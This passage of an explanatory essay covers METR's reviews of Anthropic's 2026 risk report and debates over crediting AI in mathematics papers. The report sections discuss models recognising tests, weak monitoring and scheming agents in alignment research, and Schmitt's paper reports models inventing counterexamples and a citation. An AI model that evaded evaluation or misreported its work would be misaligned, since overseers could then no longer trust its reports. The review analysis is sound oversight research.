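The figures depend on Kwa's guess that coding took half the time, and they exclude any help AI gave with other work. *My picture of the present in AI* uses a similar method to estimate an overall speed-up of only about 1.2. It also attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data.

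Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between code and results among other programmers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Kwa's simplest formula would have predicted about 67% more output from a 180% rise in code, so it may overestimate the gain, although releasing software differs from AI research.

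Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

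Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't a reliable alternative. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic nevertheless relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation. It found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

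AI's contribution becomes harder to measure as AI becomes more helpful. The best way to measure it would be to withhold AI from a random selection of tasks and compare the results, but Kwa writes that by 2026 developers so disliked working without AI that METR couldn't run such an experiment.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

These estimates have practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In April 2026 the company wrote that its progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic revised the threshold before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. As quoted by Brinsa, the report's public version describes research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

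METR could also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. That wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic meant 1.97 or 1.2.

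METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

On November 10, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting that AI had already caused a doubling.

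On METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace of progress had risen to 1.9 times the old one, but AI accounted for only 0.72 of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate and still deny that AI had doubled Anthropic's progress, which the April wording required.

### METR's review of the claim that misalignment risk was low

METR had already reviewed a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that misaligned aims were unlikely to lead Anthropic's models to do catastrophic harm. They call the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the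 review but did neither, and its comments changed none of the reviewers' conclusions.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it existed. The report supports "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, each rating such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These can add up to the stronger conclusion only if they don't fail together. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine the evidence from both its current alignment tests and its experience with earlier models. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude belongs to the model family being assessed.

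METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so the low risk was not good evidence that the alignment methods had worked. Limited capability will also not remain a reason for confidence for long, especially if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

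Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that METR's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much evidence their agreement provides. For example, suppose high and low risk seem equally likely before a review. If the review would find low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a finding of low risk raises the probability that the risk is low from 50% to only 60%.

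METR saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The private figures on acceleration were also less reassuring than the public wording. These two cases show that readers can't assume withheld evidence would leave a conclusion unchanged, but they don't establish a pattern or a motive.

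### What an outside reviewer needs to see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they shouldn't own shares in the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

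Anthropic could still redact METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This makes the loss more serious, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

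A reviewer judging how much credit AI deserves for a laboratory's research needs the scores of unreleased models, the growth in compute and staff over the same period, and records of what people and AI did at each stage. METR had much of this, but its public assessment gives no figures for AI's contribution to individual stages. Judging reliability requires the cases where safeguards failed as well as those where they worked, and a way to estimate how many failures the company missed. METR saw some failures in the internal risk report that the public report left out, but a reviewer who sees only the cases a company selected can't know how representative they are.

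Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that giving an expert evaluator access isn't enough if it publishes only a verdict. Outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to check its scientific judgements. Otherwise they can't tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR left its prompts and code out of an earlier investigation.

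METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the assessment team, who declined, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let people see the evidence who don't depend on Anthropic's permission and don't compete with it.

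Evaluators can also tell readers something about the evidence they have to withhold. METR's November assessment includes a table of the kinds of evidence METR could not describe. The October review was more useful on this point, because METR said which way the withheld examples had moved its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

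## Authorship rules: who may sign work a model produced

METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI had contributed to its research. A reader of a single paper usually has only the byline to judge this by, and perhaps a sentence about AI use near the end. A byline credits the people it names and makes them responsible for the work. Journals rarely had to separate credit from responsibility until a program could write much of a paper.

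### Why journals bar models from authorship

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the journal *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial that listed ChatGPT as an author alongside the researcher Siobhan O'Connor. The journal later removed the chatbot's name in a correction.

In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises scholarly journals, issued the rule that most publishers now follow. COPE (2023) bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The tools also have no legal standing, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The human authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they answer for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement as its own policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

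The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for all the published content (ACM, 2023). An AI agent could plausibly meet the contribution requirement, but it fails the other two.

Taking responsibility for a paper can mean having to testify in a misconduct investigation, face sanctions for fabricating data or respond to critics after publication, as Caparelli Piochi notes in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A model could write the replies to critics, but it would lose nothing if they were false.

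Authorship is less closely tied to responsibility in practice than these rules suggest. ACM lets a paper list a researcher who died before publication, if the estate agrees. The byline credits the researcher's contribution, and the surviving co-authors correct any mistakes. One could treat a model the same way, as a contributor whose human co-authors answer for the work. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher could have answered for the work while alive. The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025). He accepts that AIs can't answer for a paper but denies that an author has to.

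### Who signs a proof that a model found

Mathematicians have argued about AI authorship more than anyone, because models have produced whole proofs. In June 2026, a working group that grew out of a conference at Leiden University published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to reserve credit and responsibility for humans, on the grounds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it.

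That reason is about what caused the result, and it doesn't clearly support crediting the person named on the paper. If a model's proof rests on centuries of published mathematics, the people who wrote that mathematics have a better claim to credit than someone who typed a prompt. A byline can't list them all, so the declaration also asks authors to search for the sources behind an AI result, and to say so in the paper if they can't trace them properly.

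OpenAI took a different view in August 2026, when it published ten results from an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that putting human names to a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but credited the model with the arguments.

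Michael Harris, a member of the Leiden working group, replied in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He quotes another of the declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take "all responsibility and no credit". But Harris also describes the declaration's position as political, meaning that it doesn't follow from any abstract definition of an author. Both sides are therefore proposing a convention, and it makes sense to judge each convention by what it would lead people to do.

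One reader of Harris's post argued that whoever takes credit for a publication's good points should take the blame for its bad ones. Accountability works only if it matters to whoever is held accountable, and at present it doesn't matter to software. This is a good reason to keep a responsible person on every paper but, as another reader pointed out, a weaker reason to keep the model off. ACM already makes each human author responsible for the entire paper, so adding a model as co-author wouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

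OpenAI keeps more credit than its statement suggests, because it planned to sell the model it credited, and praise for the model is also publicity for the company. "We take responsibility" is less useful than a name, because a reader who finds a gap in one of the ten proofs needs to know who at the company understands that proof.

The same difficulty had come up in May, when OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when a co-blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck said that the whole company had achieved the result, and that nobody should single out the people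 at the end of the process.

Fortnow agreed in this case and compared the byline to that of the ATLAS Collaboration, the physicists who helped confirm the Higgs boson. But unlike OpenAI's paper, which named nobody, the ATLAS paper lists nearly three thousand people at the end. Fortnow thinks that to publish the paper formally, OpenAI would have to list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one author to handle the legal questions.

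Bubeck's defence is reasonable as an argument about credit, because the people who built the model helped cause the result, but it doesn't work for responsibility. The people at the end of the process checked the proof, so a reader would need to ask them about it. A company can hold copyright and declare a conflict of interest, which removes two of COPE's objections to AI authors. ACM's rule is stricter and doesn't allow collective authorship, so neither "OpenAI" nor the model could sign a paper in its journals.

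Fortnow would treat the same model differently once OpenAI released it. An outsider who used it to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, would have to disclose the model's role but wouldn't owe OpenAI authorship. This convention is workable, and it shows that authorship has little to do with who found the proof. In another of Fortnow's examples, a professor writes a paper with a student by email, then learns that the student was mostly passing the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its answers. The student should come off the byline, but the professor would feel odd signing alone, because half of the work merited authorship and came from a model that can't be an author.

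*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that an AI agent, Aletheia, produced all the mathematical content of a paper on numbers called eigenweights. Tony Feng signed that paper as its sole author. Feng and colleagues hold that only humans should be authors, even when an AI has done enough to earn co-authorship by the usual standard, because an author is responsible for everything in a paper. That includes crediting earlier work properly, which no computer check of the proof can guarantee.

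Feng's byline misrepresents the work under OpenAI's standard, and OpenAI's byline does so under the Leiden standard. Feng and colleagues state plainly what Aletheia did and published its prompts and outputs, so anyone who reads past the byline won't be misled. Their byline shows who is responsible for the work, but readers have to look elsewhere to see who deserves credit. This seems better for a proof, which somebody must correct if it fails, but it depends on people looking, and a hiring committee that counts publications would credit Feng with the eigenweights.

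In most cases, people and models both contribute. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* describes a physics paper about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had worked out a very complicated expression for how certain gluons interact but couldn't simplify it. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. All five authors are human, two of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's objection to human authorship of a proof made entirely by AI doesn't apply here, because people supplied the question, the groundwork and much of the checking.

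### Levels of AI involvement

If the byline can't describe the model's part in the work, the paper has to describe it elsewhere. Caparelli Piochi argues that barring models from authorship without otherwise crediting them encourages researchers to hide what the models did. The poster cites a 2024 study of 950,000 papers, which estimated that 9–16% involved AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% had disclosed it. The figures show that people underreport AI use, but not that they do so to protect their credit. Some may have thought it too minor to mention.

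Caparelli Piochi proposes four levels to replace the usual yes-or-no disclosure.

| Level | What the AI does | How the paper credits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | A citation or a mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and a human decides | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a human validates them | A structured statement of the AI's contribution |
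| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and produces the core findings | A compulsory section on the AI, and a statement of human accountability |

At levels 3 and 4, named people would take responsibility for specific aspects of the work. Most papers would need only a line or two to follow the scheme. It is weakest at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which Caparelli Piochi considers the most important. If an agent proposes ten hypotheses and a researcher picks one to test, the work fits level 2 because the AI suggested options and a human decided, but it also fits level 3 because the AI generated the hypothesis.

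A single level also hides how much a model's role can vary between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates the autonomy of the AI used in the project on a five-level scale. It gives level 4 for running experiments and deploying the model but level 2 for designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, so an overall rating of 3 would have described neither kind of work.

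*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes reporting AI involvement role by role instead. It would extend CRediT, a standard list of the roles people play in a paper, to record how much AI took part in each role and how independently. The proposal develops a suggestion from ChatGPT. The extended list would come close to naming who supplied the question, idea, execution, checking and writing, and it would let researchers study whether AI is replacing human co-authors in particular tasks. It requires more paperwork than reporting a single level, and it still relies on authors to report their AI use accurately.

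### Labels, transcripts and interaction cards

Schmitt (2025), in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves*, tried labelling authorship in much finer detail. The paper proves which choices make certain numbers in geometry as large or as small as possible. Schmitt marked human and AI paragraphs with different coloured bars in the margin and underlined some of the shorter human passages. An appendix explains what each model did and links to transcripts of the conversations. GPT-5 wrote the proof for the largest values, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the one for the smallest. Claude wrote the code that let a computer check part of the argument, and Schmitt didn't edit that code.

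The labels show who wrote the words, which isn't always who had the idea. Schmitt labelled the abstract as human, although it summarises a strategy that GPT-5 found. The conjecture came from both Schmitt, who chose the problem, and Claude, which pointed out the pattern in the simplest cases while setting up a computer search. A reader can learn this from the appendix but not from the coloured bars.

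Schmitt also reports failures. Several models claimed to have found counterexamples that were false, and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist. GPT-5's output contained a wrong formula, which Claude helped to find. Readers can judge from such details how much checking the proof needed. Providing them is laborious, because somebody has to keep the transcripts, sort the text by origin and update the labels with every revision. This was manageable for a short paper by one person but would be much harder for twenty people who use AI in every draft.

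Feng and colleagues grade results instead of sentences, using two scales. On the first, H means the core mathematics is human, C means people and AI both contributed something essential, and A means the AI produced the core without essential human help. The second rates the result's mathematical importance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The eigenweights paper is A2, and level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish.

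Having two scales prevents the common exaggeration of treating a result as a major achievement because a model produced it on its own. Aletheia solved several problems from a list of Erdős's questions on its own, but Feng and colleagues grade most of these solutions A0 and the best one A1, because the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

However, the letter grades don't measure counterfactual contribution. If a conversation with an AI leads mathematicians to the key idea but the AI supplies no mathematics of its own, the grade is H, even if the research might never have happened without the conversation.

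Alongside the grades, Feng and colleagues publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what people asked and what the AI answered. The card for eigenweights has three requests and three correct solutions. In another project, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some of them. The card makes it easy to see that this reversed the usual pattern, in which people set the direction and models carry it out.

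A card takes little work if the exchange was short. Feng and colleagues accept that a card won't suit messier collaborations. For those, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential insights.

Neither a card nor a grade shows how often the AI failed before it succeeded. Aletheia attempted 700 of Erdős's open problems and returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that experts could judge, 137 were fundamentally wrong, 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask, and only 13 answered it. For some of those 13, Aletheia had found an answer that was already published.

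The cards don't show what a model absorbed in training, which is also why it is hard to say where the agents got Overlap Density. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning for copied solutions, but concede that the model might have absorbed some in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Authors may also exaggerate the AI's part. Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians have started to do so because it brings publicity, and Schmitt warns of a similar temptation to overstate the importance of AI-assisted results. A researcher who fears losing credit has an incentive to understate the AI's part instead. Authors' descriptions of their own work could therefore be wrong in either direction, which is a strong reason to publish the raw transcripts as well.

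### Bylines in alignment research

Both of Anthropic's papers on automated alignment researchers name only people as authors. This is easy to defend, because each paper's main finding is about what agents can do, and people designed the experiments in which the agents were subjects. But agents devised Overlap Density and the winning method against deception. If Anthropic's researchers published either method separately under their own names alone, the byline would credit them with something they hadn't invented.

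Responsibility is harder to assign, since nobody could personally defend all 1,601 methods from the August experiment. Caparelli Piochi suggests that when people can't explain an AI's reasoning, the authors should answer for the procedure they used to validate the result, for being honest about its limits, and for deciding to publish despite the remaining doubt. For the August experiment, that meant answering for the separate evaluator, the hidden benchmarks and the audits, which three people could reasonably do.

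This standard suits tasks whose outcomes can be graded. It would be too lenient for a fuzzy task, which may have no validation procedure good enough to rely on, so whoever signs has to understand the argument itself.

Readers can learn little about a paper's quality from an honest byline. Researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models break down on sufficiently hard puzzles. "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a reply posted to the preprint server arXiv in June 2025, was signed by C. Opus (Anthropic's Claude Opus) and A. Lawsen. It went viral as a rebuttal, but Alex Lawsen told readers that it was a joke filled with errors, as The Decoder reported.

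Some of the criticism was sound. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) notes that one of Apple's puzzles was impossible to solve. Lawsen, not Claude, had spotted that mistake. Lawsen still thought Claude had done enough to be first author, and removed its name only because arXiv's rules required it. Readers could see from the start that a model had written much of the rebuttal, and many still took it seriously. A researcher later told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about the same quality.

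Rules at computer science venues are also changing. ACM originally required authors to disclose any text a generative model had written. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes ACM's current policy, which drops that requirement. Authors must still describe in detail any AI use in the research itself, including experimental design, code and data analysis.

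*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a co-chair of a 2027 ACM conference, argues for dropping the special disclosure of AI in research too, because when agents take part in every step, saying that the authors used AI is about as informative as saying that they used software. The co-chair would rather have complete logs, including failed runs and discarded results. An AI wrote most of the post in about an hour, and the co-chair takes full responsibility for it.

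The case for logs is convincing, but the comparison with ordinary software doesn't hold in alignment research, where the model doing the work might be scheming or share blind spots with the model under study. ACM's exemption for writing also suits the field poorly. When a question is fuzzy, readers depend heavily on how a paper presents its evidence, so they have reason to care if a model closely related to the tested one wrote the presentation.

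NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, took the opposite approach in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. According to the same post, these papers must be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. The post links such restrictions to how easily people can now mass-produce position papers. The rule would also cover much conceptual alignment research, such as arguments about which dangers matter most, where AI's mistakes are especially hard to catch.

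COPE's point about conflicts of interest matters more in alignment research than in most fields. When a Claude agent helps assess the next Claude, it has a connection to its subject that a human researcher would have to declare. Its human co-workers can declare the connection for it, since it can't do so itself. COPE and ACM require authors to describe how they used AI, but not how closely the AI is related to the model they studied.

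## OpenAI's mathematics in 2026: earlier work and rival claims

In August 2026, OpenAI credited its model with the arguments in ten proofs, assuming that the arguments were new. Within days, mathematicians traced central steps in two of the proofs to papers published since 2016. In September, the company announced a much bigger result, about the equations of fluid motion. A mathematician who had been working on a closely related problem asked whether OpenAI had used their work. Neither dispute was over whether the proofs were correct.

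### Astra's ten results

The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. They included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions and the first example of a "non-sofic" group. OpenAI estimated that the text the model generated to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices. OpenAI also released a Lean version of each proof. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

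The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as its own. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately disregarding other people's work and said this pointed to research misconduct.

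The missing citation is a serious fault, but it doesn't show intent. It could be the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues had warned of, which someone who doesn't know the field won't recognise.

The complaint about the group-theory result was different. A group is a collection of operations that combine in an orderly way, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it faithfully in a particular sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't. The key step in the construction combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

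Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. The original press release said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would have concluded that the field had been stuck, and the two papers show that it hadn't, though one could defend the wording narrowly because a new method is not yet progress on the main result. OpenAI later changed the text to say only that each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

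An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. Miller hadn't called the proof wrong, so taking responsibility for its correctness doesn't address Miller's objection. The standards for human mathematicians are the right ones to apply, but they include citing the source of a central argument before publication.

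OpenAI had made a cruder mistake with GPT-5. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that the model had solved problems posed by Erdős, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, hadn't known of those papers. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom thought much more highly of the Astra results, rating them above the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. Credit for the group theory result should be shared between the earlier researchers, who had the two ideas, and Astra, which combined them into a proof that nobody had found.

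### Why a correct proof can contain a borrowed idea

A Lean check shows only that each step of a proof follows logically, not who first thought of it. Suppose one student copies Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into Lean, and another works out the same proof unaided. Both files would pass, and they could be identical, so no program could tell from the files which student copied the proof.

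Showing that an idea is new requires comparing it with everything already published, which often uses different notation. One earlier paper is enough to show that an idea is old, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a relevant paper.

Computer checking may even make missing citations more likely. Mathematicians used to have to understand a long proof before they could trust it, and an expert who understood it had a good chance of recognising where its ideas came from. Now a company can trust a proof checked in Lean even if no expert in the field has read it. Experts recognised the older ideas in Astra's proofs only after the announcement.

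Lean files are more useful for settling who finished first. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a weekly digest about AI and science, reports Lance Fortnow's observation that Lean files now work as timestamps in priority disputes. A dated file shows that someone had a complete proof by that date, though not how they got it. The issue also quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

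### Euler and Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The September dispute concerned three results that are easy to confuse. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that can't be compressed. If $u$ is the fluid's velocity, then

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f$$

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion), and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

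The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that motion without an outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a fluid under a smooth outside force can blow up. Setting $\nu=0$ removes the viscosity and gives the Euler equations, for which the same question arises.

| Result | Viscosity | Outside force | Who proved blow-up |
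|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | None | Smooth | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with AI tools |
| Unforced Euler | None | None | OpenAI's agents |
| Forced Navier–Stokes (C and D) | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents |

For Euler, the unforced result is stronger than the forced one, because a force of zero is also a smooth force. Neither Euler result settles the Navier–Stokes question, because viscosity might prevent the blow-up. None of the three results shows whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force.

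All of this work drew on that of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blow-ups with non-smooth forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to do the same with smooth forces, and Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites.

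### From the rumour to the announcement

Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, though Buckmaster describes their project as purely personal. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The following dates come from Buckmaster and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
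|---|---|
| August 15 | After about a year of work, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the forced Euler result |
| August 22 | They verify it in Lean and begin to make the proof readable |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair will soon post results; the mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing |
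| September 5 | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| September 6 | OpenAI completes the Lean check, which took another 17 hours, and speaks to Buckmaster twice |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, and Buckmaster publishes an account of the talks |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Quanta Magazine reported that the two announcements came 12 hours apart. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, called the pair's version hastily published. Buckmaster apologised for its quality and said that outside pressure had kept them from spending weeks on it as planned.

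The rumour was wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the rumour still led OpenAI to spend what its executives later described as millions of dollars.

OpenAI assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. It also gave the system easier problems, including unforced Euler, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once.

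Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue, because a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches. OpenAI's own description supports Buckmaster on how much people directed the work. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics (TNW, *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*). Both men's accounts can be true if people decided where to put the effort and agents worked out the proof, but "very little human input" is a poor summary of that arrangement.

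### The offer and the quarrel over Alpöge's name

OpenAI says it contacted the pair after the Lean check because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise their priority. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck promised that all the academic accolades would go to the two mathematicians.

Buckmaster describes two proposals. Under one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledge that an internal model had found it. Buckmaster declined both proposals, and says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author.

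Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says the remark that things "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" was about the rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he says a competitor's employee should not author. In Bubeck's view, Alpöge also didn't count as an independent academic, because by the two mathematicians' own account their work on Euler had involved Anthropic's internal models.

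The two accounts are closer than the public argument suggested. In both, the question of Alpöge's name arose over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, though they disagree about what Bubeck asked for and in what tone. The second proposal was odd because OpenAI had objected to human names on AI-generated proofs a month earlier, and was now offering lead authorship to Buckmaster, who hadn't seen the proof. He could have earned credit for rewriting the proof so that people could understand it, but not for discovering it.

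When Buckmaster said that the talks would become public if OpenAI went ahead as proposed, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, but he apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that everyone at the company had acted with integrity. TNW noted that no independent process has tested either account of the private conversations.

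Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter on September 11, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it with a note saying that it grew out of a week's discussion. The letter doesn't name OpenAI. It argues that solving famous problems used to be a sign of new understanding, and that AI companies now pursue the solutions as a benchmark. It says the companies often announce results in such a rush that nobody has time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

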